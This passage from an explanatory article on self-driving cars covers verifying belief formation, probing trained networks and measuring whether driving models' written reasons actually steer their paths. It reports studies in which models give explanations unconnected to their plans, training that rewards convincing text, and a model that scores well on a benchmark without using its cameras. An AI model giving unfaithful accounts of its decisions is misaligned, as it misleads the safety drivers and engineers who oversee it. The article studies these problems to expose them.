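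An engineer can use such results to decide which sensors a machine needs. Rakow calls a combination of knowledge, observations and possible beliefs *weakly relevant* if it is sufficient and removing any part would make it insufficient. Suppose a car must calculate its average acceleration, and rain disturbs its position readings but not its speed readings. Speed and time are then sufficient, but position and time are not. If the knowledge base contains the statement that it won't rain, position and time are also sufficient, and the car can do without the speed sensor. If that statement is false, the calculated acceleration may be wrong.

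### What a successful check leaves open

A belief formation can be optimal without producing true beliefs. The Ego whose two false beliefs cancel out counts as optimal if its knowledge base allows those beliefs. With the permanently faulty sensor, the construction algorithm could solve the problem by pairing a red reading with the belief that the car is blue and slow. Knowledge-consistency allows this because it requires beliefs to be consistent with the knowledge base, not with sensor readings. If the engineer also required beliefs to match the latest reading, no belief formation would solve the problem. Engineers who want Ego to be right about some fact, and not merely to act well, have to build that requirement into the knowledge base.

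The measure of success also depends only on the worst case. If the other car is slow, even the ideal driver can't turn without a collision, so avoiding collisions is the most any driver can guarantee across both cases. Read literally, the definition accepts a rule that treats every oncoming car as slow. An Ego with this rule never collides, but it also never turns. The engineer can exclude the rule by replacing the second goal with fast ⇒ ◇(yₑ = 3), which requires a turn whenever the other car is fast. An overly cautious rule can therefore pass the check if the goals don't specify when a car must make progress.

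The computation can also take extremely long. Constructing a strategy from goals in temporal logic is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose a problem of size n takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. A problem of size 5 would then take about four seconds, and one of size 6 about 585 years. Checking finished rules also requires this computation, because the algorithm constructs strategies to find what the ideal driver can guarantee and which actions each belief justifies. Many practical problems may be far easier than the worst case, but Rakow works only with small examples and reports no running times. She intends the method for early design, when models are still simple and abstract.

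The list of beliefs can grow just as fast. Ten independent yes-or-no facts about a scene give 1,024 possible worlds. If a belief can be any non-empty set of these worlds, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 possible beliefs, a number with 309 digits. Designers have to leave out nearly all of them and may leave out one that a car needs.

The most serious limit is that the proof applies only to the design-time world. In the two-car world, every red car is fast. If a slow red car appeared on a real road, Ego would read its colour correctly, believe that it was fast and turn into its path. If a fast blue car appeared, Ego would only miss an opportunity to turn. Neither case would contradict the proof, since neither car exists in the model. If Uber's engineers had built a design-time world without pedestrians who cross between junctions, their prediction rules might have passed too. Rakow leaves the gap between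 the model and the real world to later design steps. As future work, she proposes studying how far the world can depart from the model before a belief formation stops working.

### Is a neural network a finite automaton too?

Rakow introduces regular belief formation to describe systems with written rules, but her definition would also cover many trained networks. Digital computers store numbers with finite precision, so a network with fixed memory and finite-precision inputs can be in only finitely many states, which makes it a finite automaton. In principle, one could write a regular expression for each of its beliefs and run the same check.

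In practice, there are far too many states. A small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, might store 128 numbers of 16 bits each. That gives 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible memory states, a number with 617 digits, compared with 32 for the three-in-five rule. Written rules can also have a huge number of states. A Kalman filter that stores a pedestrian's position and speed in two dimensions as 32-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible estimates, before counting their uncertainties.

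Engineers can still prove things about the filter because each number has a defined meaning and a short formula updates it. For example, they can see from the formula for P that a surprising reading can't change the filter's stated confidence, though rounding errors need separate treatment. Errors in the three-in-five rule are easy to find and fix because each state also has a defined meaning, such as 01010 for two detections in the last five frames. Nobody assigns such meanings to a network's memory during ordinary training. If an engineer found that the network's belief kept switching between two memory states, they couldn't tell from the numbers alone what to change.

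Researchers have tried to replace a network's memory with a manageable number of states. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) does this by inserting discrete elements into a trained network that chooses actions. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020), Carr, Jansen and Topcu used a similar technique to extract an automaton that existing verification tools could check against a model of the system. If the automaton failed, they used a diagnosis of the failure to adjust its memory size or retrain the network.

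A proof about an extracted automaton doesn't automatically apply to the network. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the observation that a smaller automaton often exists, but fits it to the network's decisions only on sampled runs and only as closely as possible. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) points out that when a method compares two candidate automata, their agreement doesn't guarantee that they match the network. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such extraction is also restricted to small networks, because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the network's memory.

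An engineer can avoid the mismatch by installing the extracted automaton in the machine and discarding the network. The proof then covers the software that runs, even though training produced it. The automaton's states may still have no stated meaning, so people could verify the automaton without being able to interpret them.

### Proving choices instead of beliefs

Other researchers study whether a program chooses correctly given its beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. They use belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs with explicit lists of beliefs, goals (desires) and the goals they are currently pursuing (intentions). An agent also has plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a series of actions. A cruise-control agent might have the goal of reaching the speed limit and a plan to accelerate if it believes this is safe.

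Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue that the most important thing to verify is that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They therefore replace the usual safety property, □¬bad, with

□B¬bad

where B means "the agent believes". The usual property says that nothing bad ever happens, while theirs says that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening.

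To check such properties, the researchers use model checking, which explores every possible execution of a system. Their tool, AJPF, runs the agent's actual program, so there is no separate model of the program that could contain mistakes. They list every belief the sensors could supply and let the tool try all combinations, which avoids having to model how the real world produces those beliefs.

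Proofs about a cruise-control agent show that whenever the car accelerates, the agent believes it is a safe distance from the car in front, and that the agent changes lane only if it believes this is safe. A formula outside the agent's decision-making program calculates whether the distance is safe, and the proofs assume that this calculation is correct. If the formula left out the distance the car covers before its brakes respond, the proofs would still hold, but the agent would underestimate the distance it needed. At 30 metres per second, with a half-second delay, it would be wrong by at least 15 metres.

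To draw conclusions about the real world, the researchers add assumptions about the sensors and surroundings. In their example, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a buried person. Model checking shows that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. The researchers then assume that the robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square, that it is always right about its own position, and that the person doesn't move. A theorem prover derives from the model-checking result and these assumptions that the robot will find the person. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the two might never be in the same square at the same time. This approach makes the assumptions easy to see, whereas they might be hidden in the code of a detailed model of the world.

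This kind of check would find no fault in the Ego with the permanently swapped colours. That car turns only when it believes the other car is fast, which is the property an engineer would ask the tool to prove. Rakow's check includes the other car's true speed, so it finds the fault, but only if the engineer knows about the faulty sensor and puts it in the design-time world.

Checking the agent alone can still take a long time. Dennis and colleagues also verified an agent that controls a satellite. Checking one property, which allowed for failures in any of three thrusters, took 79 minutes and required 16,609 states. For a stronger property, about recovering from a failure, they could include only one faulty thruster because adding the other two made the automaton too large to construct in a reasonable time.

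### A case study: joining a platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together, with a professional driver in the first and automatic control in the others. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) verifies the program that decides when a vehicle joins or leaves. To join in the middle, a vehicle asks the leader for permission. The leader tells another vehicle to widen its gap from about 5 metres to about 17, then grants permission. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane, automatic speed control takes over, and automatic steering follows once the vehicle is less than 20 metres behind the one in front.

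One property that Kamali and colleagues proved is, with shortened names,

□(G join ∧ ¬B agreed) → □¬D change-lane

where G marks a goal, B a belief and D an action. If a vehicle wants to join but never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lane. They also proved that a vehicle never switches on automatic speed control unless it believes that it has changed lane, and never switches on automatic steering unless it believes that it is close enough to the vehicle in front. Another property guarantees progress: if the vehicle asks to join, eventually receives the agreement and isn't yet in the right lane, it will eventually start the lane change.

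AJPF took about 12 hours to check some of these properties, even though it examined only one vehicle's program. Checking a whole platoon was infeasible because the tool would have had to explore every combination of beliefs and messages. The researchers built a simpler model by hand, with a leader and three followers. It leaves out each agent's internal reasoning but includes timing, such as 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change. A different model checker, Uppaal, verified this model's properties in less than three seconds. In the model, a joining vehicle has the leader's agreement only if the gap is already open, and a successful join takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

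Together, these proofs show that the agent starts to change lane only if it believes that the leader has agreed, and that the leader agrees only once the gap is open. But a corrupted message could still make the vehicle believe in an agreement that the leader never sent. The vehicle could then start to change lane when there is no gap, without violating any of the properties proved about its agent. Kamali and colleagues say they can be sure of the agent's decisions as long as their simplified models of its surroundings are correct.

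The program the researchers verified also controls the vehicles in their simulator, and they tested the system on small outdoor rovers. However, the program has no procedures for keeping the platoon safe when messages arrive late, or for breaking it up when the delay is too long. When the researchers tried to add these procedures, the number of states grew so much that AJPF could no longer verify any property.

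## How trained networks build beliefs and how far these can be read

The platoon proofs take the vehicle's beliefs as given. In most driverless cars, trained networks supply at least some of those beliefs. How much an engineer can read of these beliefs depends on how far the trained part of the system extends from the sensors towards the steering wheel.

### From labelled boxes to a single network

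The most readable of the common designs feeds the output of a trained detector into a tracker that follows written rules, as Weng and colleagues did. The detector receives an image as an array of brightness values. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After many layers, the network produces a list of boxes, each with a position, size, class (such as "pedestrian") and confidence score. People gave these outputs their meaning when they chose what to label in the training images. The tracker's rules then match the boxes to tracks and confirm or drop each track.

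The car's belief is stored in the list of tracks, where every entry has a name and a unit. Only the steps inside the detector are opaque. However, the list limits what the planner can use. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), the planner in a modular system works from the predicted paths of other road users, the car's own position and map data. If the list has no field for whether a pedestrian is looking at her phone, the planner can't take that into account.

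Other networks combine the images from all the cameras into one map of the scene, viewed from above. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, name UniAD and VAD as examples. Such a network projects what it has extracted from each image onto a grid on the ground. If the grid has 200 by 200 cells and each cell holds 256 numbers, the map contains about 10 million numbers. Each cell has a known location, but nobody has assigned a meaning to the numbers in it. Smaller networks called heads take the map as input and produce boxes, lane lines and predicted movements.

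Here the map holds the belief. People still define what the boxes mean, but a planner that reads the map directly can respond to something missing from every head's output. It can also ignore a pedestrian that a head detects correctly, as with the dashboard label described earlier.

End-to-end models can work without bounding boxes, which saves the cost of labelling them. The network in *Driving on Registers* (2026) turns camera images into thousands of tokens, which are vectors of numbers, and condenses them into a few learned tokens before it plans a path. People defined what the pixels, the car's measured speed and the planned path mean. Any beliefs the system forms about other road users are held in the unlabelled tokens between these inputs and the path.

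Several end-to-end models from 2025 and 2026 also write out a reason for what they do. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chip maker NVIDIA describes one that works as follows:

1. An encoder turns two seconds of video from several cameras, along with the car's recent movement, into tokens.
2. A language model trained on driving scenes reads the tokens and writes a sentence with a decision and its cause, for example that the car will move left because a stopped truck blocks the right side of the lane.
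3. A second network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 64 pairs of values. Each pair gives the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path for a tenth of a second.

The action expert computes the path from the language model's stored internal vectors for the images, the movement and the readable sentence, so it can use information from the images without relying on the sentence. The belief is spread across those vectors. In routine driving there may be no sentence to read. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) explains that the smaller Alpamayo 2 Edge generates reasoning only when needed, to save computation.

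### What training rewards

Training sets the weights by means of a loss function, a formula that compares the network's outputs with the right answers. For a classifier, the usual loss on one image is

L = −log p(correct class)

A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. An end-to-end model that learns by imitation might instead minimise

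L = Σᵢ ‖ŵᵢ − wᵢ‖²

where wᵢ is the position of a human driver's car at step i and ŵᵢ is the position the network planned. After each batch of examples, the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Neither formula contains the network's internal state, so neither favours a state that people can read. Suppose one layer computes a vector h linearly, and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix M, an engineer could replace h with Mh and W with WM⁻¹. Since (WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh, the outputs and the loss would stay the same. But if the third number in h was a pedestrian's distance, the third number in Mh may be a mixture of that distance, the width of the lane and the brightness of the sky.

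A network's internal state doesn't have to be true for the network to match recorded human driving. Drivers who stop for people at a crossing often stop behind cars that have already stopped. A network that brakes whenever the car in front brakes will match many recordings of these drivers without representing pedestrians.

In an extreme example, Song and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model on about 50,000 samples of recorded driving. With camera images, written reasoning and a text description of the car's recent movement and route, its three-second plans scored 92.56 on a standard benchmark. A version trained without images or reasoning scored 92.92, while one with images and reasoning but no text description scored only 54.56. The version without images can't detect a red light, and apparently does well by continuing the car's present movement. Because a model can score this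 well without images, the benchmark is a poor test of whether any model uses its cameras.

Engineers can add terms for intermediate results to the training loss, as in L = L_path + λ₁L_boxes + λ₂L_motion. These terms make the heads more accurate and push information about objects into the shared map, but they don't make the planner use that information.

In NVIDIA's reasoning model, the loss also covers the written sentence. With o for the observations, r for the reasoning and a for the actions, it is

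L = −log π(r, a | o) = −log π(r | o) − log π(a | r, o)

The last term can be small even if the network doesn't use r, as long as o is enough to predict a. A network can therefore learn to write good sentences and plan good paths as two nearly separate skills.

Human annotators write some of the sentences in the training data, and models such as GPT-5 write most of them. Both look for causes only in the two seconds before a decision, but use the next six seconds to establish what the driver decided. The network therefore learns to write an observer's explanation rather than the driver's own reasons. NVIDIA then adds reinforcement learning, which rewards good reasoning, good paths and agreement between the two. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this stage improved agreement by 37%. However, a sentence and a path can agree either because the sentence shaped the path or because the network derived both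 from the same images.

### Confidence on unfamiliar input

Training also shapes a detector's confidence. The last layer gives each class a score zᵢ, and many classifiers turn these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network scores an image 2 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for vehicle. The probability of "pedestrian" is then 67%. Multiplying all three scores by three keeps their order but raises the probability to 95%. Once the network classifies its training images correctly, scaling up the scores still lowers the loss, so training can raise its confidence without making it more accurate.

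The probabilities also have to add up to 1 across the classes the engineers chose. If the camera shows a horse, this network still has to divide 100% between pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle, and the formula does not force the three scores to be equal when an image is unlike the training data. Engineers can add a "none of these" class or correct the probabilities using new images, but the correction is reliable only for images similar to the new ones.

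Errors in a network's output carry over into the written rules that use it. The Bayes filter described earlier reached a probability of 99% after two detections, assuming a false-alarm rate of 1%. If fog raises that rate to 10%, two detections justify a probability of only 45%, but the filter still computes 99% because its formula uses the old rate.

An end-to-end model can fail on input that is only slightly odd. Song and colleagues gave one of their models a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's forward speed, and left the camera images unchanged. In a test on 300 scenes, the end of the planned path moved by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the false speed would have carried the car.

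The Santa Monica collision may be a related failure involving a rare event, but NHTSA is investigating it and the cause isn't yet established. If a trained network supplied the taxi's expectations about children it couldn't yet see, those expectations would have depended on its training examples. A fleet records many parked cars, but a child runs out from behind very few of them.

### Probes

Researchers who want to know what a network represents often train a probe, a small classifier whose input is the network's internal activity. They run the network on many scenes, save the vector h from one layer each time, and note a fact about each scene, such as whether a cyclist is ahead. Then, without changing the network, they fit

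p(fact | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

on some of the scenes and test it on the others. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) traces these linear probes to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. Researchers have since used them to find the position of the pieces inside a network that plays the board game Othello. A probe is deliberately simple, so that it can pick out information the network has already arranged but can do little computation of its own.

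A high probe score may not show that the network has learned the fact being probed. The probe could learn to recognise which drive a scene came from, so *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) tests it on entire drives left out of the training data. The fact might also be easy to compute from the raw input, so Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, train a second probe on that input and count only the difference between the two probes' scores.

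The study covered three models. One imitates recorded drivers, one learned by trial and error in a simulator, and one, called SMART, predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. The first two receive the positions of other vehicles directly, so any failure in them comes after perception. The probes had to predict where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later, on a grid of squares 12.5 metres wide.

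The models represented more about vehicles' future positions than the raw input revealed, mostly for vehicles making simple movements. With more training data, they became better at disregarding vehicles that would soon be far away, but they did not single out which nearby vehicles were getting closer. In the imitating model's simulated collisions, the signal for vehicles close to the car rose clearly only in the last second before impact. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 15 metres in that time, but needs about 16 metres to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared.

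A probe's success doesn't show that the planner uses what the probe has found. To test that, researchers change the information inside the network and see whether the plan changes. A linear probe is convenient for this because its weights give a direction in the internal space for each square of the grid. Jeon and colleagues took the vector g that represented one nearby vehicle and replaced it with

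g′ = g + (α / |S|) Σₛ wₛ

where wₛ is the probe's direction for a chosen square at future time s, |S| is the number of future times, and α sets the strength of the change. The later layers then ran as usual. In most cases the researchers moved the vehicle's predicted position into the car's own path, and in the rest they corrected a false prediction.

The car's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitating model, 37 of 58 for the model trained in simulation and 40 of 64 for SMART. The models therefore use these predictions in planning, at least some of the time. The researchers read the changed plan with another probe, on a later layer, and did not let the altered models drive, so it is unclear whether the car's driving would have changed too. A strong intervention can also put a network into a state that never occurs in ordinary driving.

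In another experiment, which needed no access to the models' internals, they randomly removed other vehicles from 10,000 scenes. With no other traffic, the models left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. The models must have been using other vehicles for something besides avoiding them, perhaps as a clue to where the road went. The effect shrank with more training data.

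### Concepts with names built in

Engineers can make a network pass its information through concepts that people have named, instead of searching the finished network for meaning. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional did this with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which they published in *Nature* in September 2026. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* explains that the researchers insert a trained module into the middle of an existing planner. The module converts the planner's internal activity into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner has to use these concepts to choose the path. The researchers trained the module on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, and also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions.

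*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that driving performance differed by less than 1% from that of leading planners. Tomov, a senior author of the study, also describes two incidents from tests of an experimental Motional planner with known gaps. In one, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, and the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there.

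In the other incident, the car repeatedly stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The concepts showed that the planner was not doing so. According to MIT News, it had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had stopped the car. Tomov adds that the vehicle as a whole detected the cyclist. The planner therefore did not act on information that the car had. After seeing the display, the driver became more careful around the cyclist.

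The cone incident shows the difference between a true belief and a faithful explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the action. "Approaching stopped vehicle" was a false description of the road, but it correctly explained why the car braked. Its falsehood made it more useful, because it revealed the mistaken belief that led the car to brake.

Tomov and his colleagues call their explanations causally faithful because the final part of the planner acts only on the concepts. This is a stronger basis than a probe offers, since the information a probe reads may play no role in the decision. But if a concept is a number rather than a yes or no, its exact value can encode other information, so "close to cyclist" might also carry something about the width of the road. The guarantee also covers only the planner with the module installed, and similar driving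 scores don't prove that the original planner makes each decision for the same reason. Finally, the planner's concepts can't explain a stop that another system ordered, which is why the researchers needed further analysis to identify the emergency brake.

In an online study using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, the explanations also significantly improved non-experts' predictions of what the car would do, MIT News reports.

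### Whether the written reason steers the car

A written reason is easier to understand than a list of concepts, but most reasoning models are not designed to ensure that the path depends on it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, fed it back and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, because any change of wording can shift a path a little. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

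The table gives their results for three of the models on 349 recorded driving events. The distances are averages over the whole path.

| Model | Text deleted | Stated decision changed | Cameras blanked | Path went the stated way, left or right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

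AutoVLA usually drives the way its text indicates, but deleting the text affects its path more than changing the decision does. A match between text and action is therefore weak evidence that the text caused the action. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, so a command to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a left turn.

Alpamayo-1.5 shows nearly the reverse. Changing the stated decision moves its path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras does, so the content of the sentence has some influence. Yet deleting the sentence has almost no effect, which suggests the model can get nearly the same path from its other inputs. Its stated direction matches its path less than half the time. The measure may cause part of this mismatch because it uses the sideways position of the path's end. If a car moves half a metre to the right within its lane while the road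 bends left, it still ends up further left. AutoVLA scores high on the same events, so the measure is probably not useless, but the two models' sentences may describe different kinds of manoeuvre.

According to Manalu and colleagues, the two Alpamayo models share an architecture, but only Alpamayo-1.5 had reinforcement learning after its supervised training. When the researchers inserted a decision from a different scene, Alpamayo-R1's path moved 2% as far as it did when the cameras were blanked, and Alpamayo-1.5's moved 14% as far. The reinforcement learning seems to have made the path more sensitive to the text without making the stated direction a better guide to the path.

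Manalu and colleagues also edited the video to remove the object that a model had given as its reason. The new explanations consistently left the object out, so the text does respond to what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would move right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, but planned almost the same path as before.

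Song and colleagues found an even weaker link between the written reasoning and the planned path in the models they trained themselves. Replacing the decision in the text with an incompatible one from another scene lowered the planning score only from 92.56 to 92.39. In every sample they inspected, mirroring the description of the car's past movement switched the side of the planned manoeuvre, while the text still correctly supported the original side. Their benchmark favours models that continue the present movement, so it may understate what reasoning contributes in harder scenes. In NVIDIA's own tests, by contrast, a model that wrote reasons planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. Training a model to write reasons may improve its driving even if a particular sentence has little effect on a particular path.

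In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify which objects matter. They sorted the objects in real street scenes into those that affect the car now (such as a green light), those that could soon affect it (a pedestrian beside a crossing) and those that are irrelevant (a parked van). They then put 7,285 questions to 13 models. Most questions had two possible answers and the rest had four, so guessing would score about 46%. The best model scored 70.6%, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not plan better paths when the researchers changed the scene, although a sample of 13 models is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that vision-language models changed their decisions about as often when the researchers masked irrelevant objects as when they masked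 relevant ones, whereas people changed theirs only when relevant objects were masked.

### Finding faults and hiding them

NVIDIA argues in *Alpamayo-R1* that written reasons let people understand a car's decisions and let other software check them while the car drives. Song and colleagues reply, in effect, that this apparent interpretability can mislead. If a plan doesn't depend on its stated reason, a reviewer who approves the reason has not checked the plan. Some researchers conclude that high-stakes systems should use models that people can interpret from the start.

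The harm an unfaithful explanation does depends on who uses it and how much time they have. An engineer can treat it as a hypothesis and test it, as the Motional team did when they removed the cone and ran the car again. If the explanation is wrong, the engineer loses a few hours. A safety driver approaching a cyclist has no time to test it. If the display had shown "slowing for cyclist" only because that phrase usually fits such scenes, it would have reinforced the driver's mistaken trust in the planner.

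Better-written reasons could make this worse. NVIDIA has trained a separate model, AlpaJudge, to grade written reasoning in line with human judgements, and uses the grades as training rewards. Grading the text alone rewards a convincing account of the scene, whether or not the planned path depends on it. To reward faithfulness, training would also need a test like Manalu and colleagues' edits, in which the car has to plan a different path when its reason changes.

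## What learned belief building gains in capability

An engineer who distrusts a network's stated reasons could insist on written rules throughout the system. The loss of capability depends on the task and is largest at the first step, where a car identifies objects from sensor readings.

### Recognising objects in images

A pedestrian who fills 40 by 100 pixels of a camera image reaches the software as 4,000 brightness values, and a cloud passing over the sun can change all of them. Nobody has written rules that turn such values into the belief that a pedestrian is present nearly as reliably as a trained network does.

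The best-known hand-designed method for detecting people in images was already partly learned. In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, Dalal and Triggs (2005) wrote a formula that divides an image into small cells and measures the directions of the edges in each. A training procedure then learned which patterns of edges indicate a person. Benenson and colleagues (2014) reported in *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* that this method missed about 68% of pedestrians on a benchmark filmed from a car. That miss rate is an average over settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image. By 2016, detectors that used a neural network's features had reduced the average to under 10%.

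General image recognition changed in the same way. In a 2012 contest with 1,000 object classes, a network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton left the right class out of its five guesses for 15.3% of images. The runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features, did so for 26.2%. Three years later, the best networks did so for less than 4%.

### Predicting movement

Once a detector has produced positions and speeds, a written rule can compete with learned models at predicting motion. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) tested the rule that a pedestrian keeps the speed and direction of her last observed step. They compared it with neural networks on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places, including university campuses. For each place, the networks trained on the other four, then received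 3.2 seconds of each path and predicted the next 4.8 seconds.

The rule's average error was 0.39 metres, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 metres for two leading networks. Other networks make 20 guesses and are scored only on the closest. When the researchers gave the rule 20 guesses too, by randomly varying the direction, its average error was 0.28 metres, compared with 0.32 for the best of these networks. But that network beat the rule in three of the five places.

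The networks did badly partly because they had learned how people walked in particular places. In one recording, made outside a hotel, most people walk at right angles to the main direction in the other recordings. A standard recurrent network had an error of 2.91 metres on that recording, compared with 0.27 metres for the rule.

An average error can hide the cases that matter most for safe driving. Suppose 95 of 100 pedestrians walk straight on and five turn into the road. A rule whose predictions are off by 0.5 metres for the first group and 5 metres for the second has an average error of 0.73 metres. A network that halves the error for those who turn, to 2.5 metres, but is off by 0.65 metres for everyone else has an average error of 0.74 metres. Most drivers would prefer the network despite its slightly higher average error.

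Learned models have an advantage in longer-range prediction. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) describes a model that groups recorded paths and learns where people tend to change direction. The model's predictions included a pedestrian's final destination 95% of the time, compared with 39% for a constant-velocity model. However, the learned model could predict several destinations at once, which made it more likely to include the correct one.

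Cars interact more than pedestrians on a campus do. A common written rule for them is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the car in front:

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v₀ is the speed the driver wants, s\* is the gap the driver wants, a is the maximum acceleration, and δ controls how early the car eases off. In this example, a = 1 m/s², δ = 4, v₀ = 15 m/s and s\* = 20 m. A car driving at 10 m/s with a 40 m gap accelerates at 0.55 m/s². With a 10 m gap, it brakes at 3.2 m/s².

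Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, used IDM and the learned model SMART to simulate the traffic in 1,000 recorded scenes with many interactions. IDM's cars ended up 7.4 metres from the real ones on average, compared with 3.7 metres for SMART's. In randomly chosen scenes, the errors were 6.5 and 3.6 metres. IDM keeps cars in the middle of their lane, so it cannot reproduce a lane change or a driver edging around an obstacle.

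### The 2023 nuPlan challenge

nuPlan is a simulator and benchmark for planning, made from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. A planner drives a simulated car through 15-second scenes. It receives a detailed map and the true position of every road user, so the benchmark tests prediction and decisions but not perception. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, time to collision, speed limits and comfort. A collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces the score for that scene to zero. In the non-reactive version, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. In the reactive version, they follow IDM.

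Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe a planner with written rules, PDM-Closed. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the lanes that lead along the route.
2. It predicts that all other road users will keep their present speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 candidate paths, combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. IDM sets the acceleration for each.
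4. It simulates four seconds of each path and scores the result for safety, progress and comfort.
5. It chooses the best path, or brakes hard if even that one leads to a collision within two seconds.

On Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, PDM-Closed scored 93 in non-reactive traffic and 92 in reactive traffic. The best existing learned planner in the comparison scored 73 and 72. IDM alone, a rule more than twenty years old, scored 76 and 77.

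The team won the 2023 challenge against 24 others, scoring 90 overall to the runner-up's 87. Its entry included a learned component because a third of the score depended on predicting the path a human driver had taken. The component adjusted the planned path only beyond the first two seconds, and the simulator's controller used only the first two. On Val14, a later version raised the prediction score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove.

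Good prediction of a human driver's path did not produce good driving. A small network that saw only the lane's centre line and the car's own movement had the best prediction score, 86, but its driving scores were only 50 and 54. Its small errors added up until the car left the road. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by the benchmark's creators, concludes that learned planners need further processing of their output before they can drive in closed loop.

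PDM-Closed had advantages that it would not have on a real road. It chose paths with a formula that closely resembled the benchmark's score, and the reactive traffic used the same car-following rule as its candidate paths. It also could not change lanes, which Val14 rarely penalised.

### Results since 2023

Researchers have since added interPlan, a set of 80 nuPlan scenes altered to include parked obstacles, jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic. The table combines results from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), *ExecDiffuser* (2026), *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, and *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025). All scores are for reactive traffic.

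| Planner | Method | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Written rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| SPDM, which adds lane changes | Written rules | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned from human driving | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| ExecDiffuser | Learned from human driving | 87.1 | 38.4 |
| PPO | Learned by trial and error | 67.2 | 42.1 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned by trial and error | 93.8 | Not reported |
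| Mosaic | Rules and learning combined | 94.2 | 54.1 |

GIGAFLOW is a learned planner that beat PDM-Closed on Val14, by only 1.7 points. It trained for ten days on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, in which copies of the same network controlled the vehicles. The result is hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) trained planners in a similar way, but they fell short of GIGAFLOW on two other benchmarks, partly because the reward gave the car no incentive to halt at stop signs. People still have to write rules for this kind of training, as rewards, and they can leave one out.

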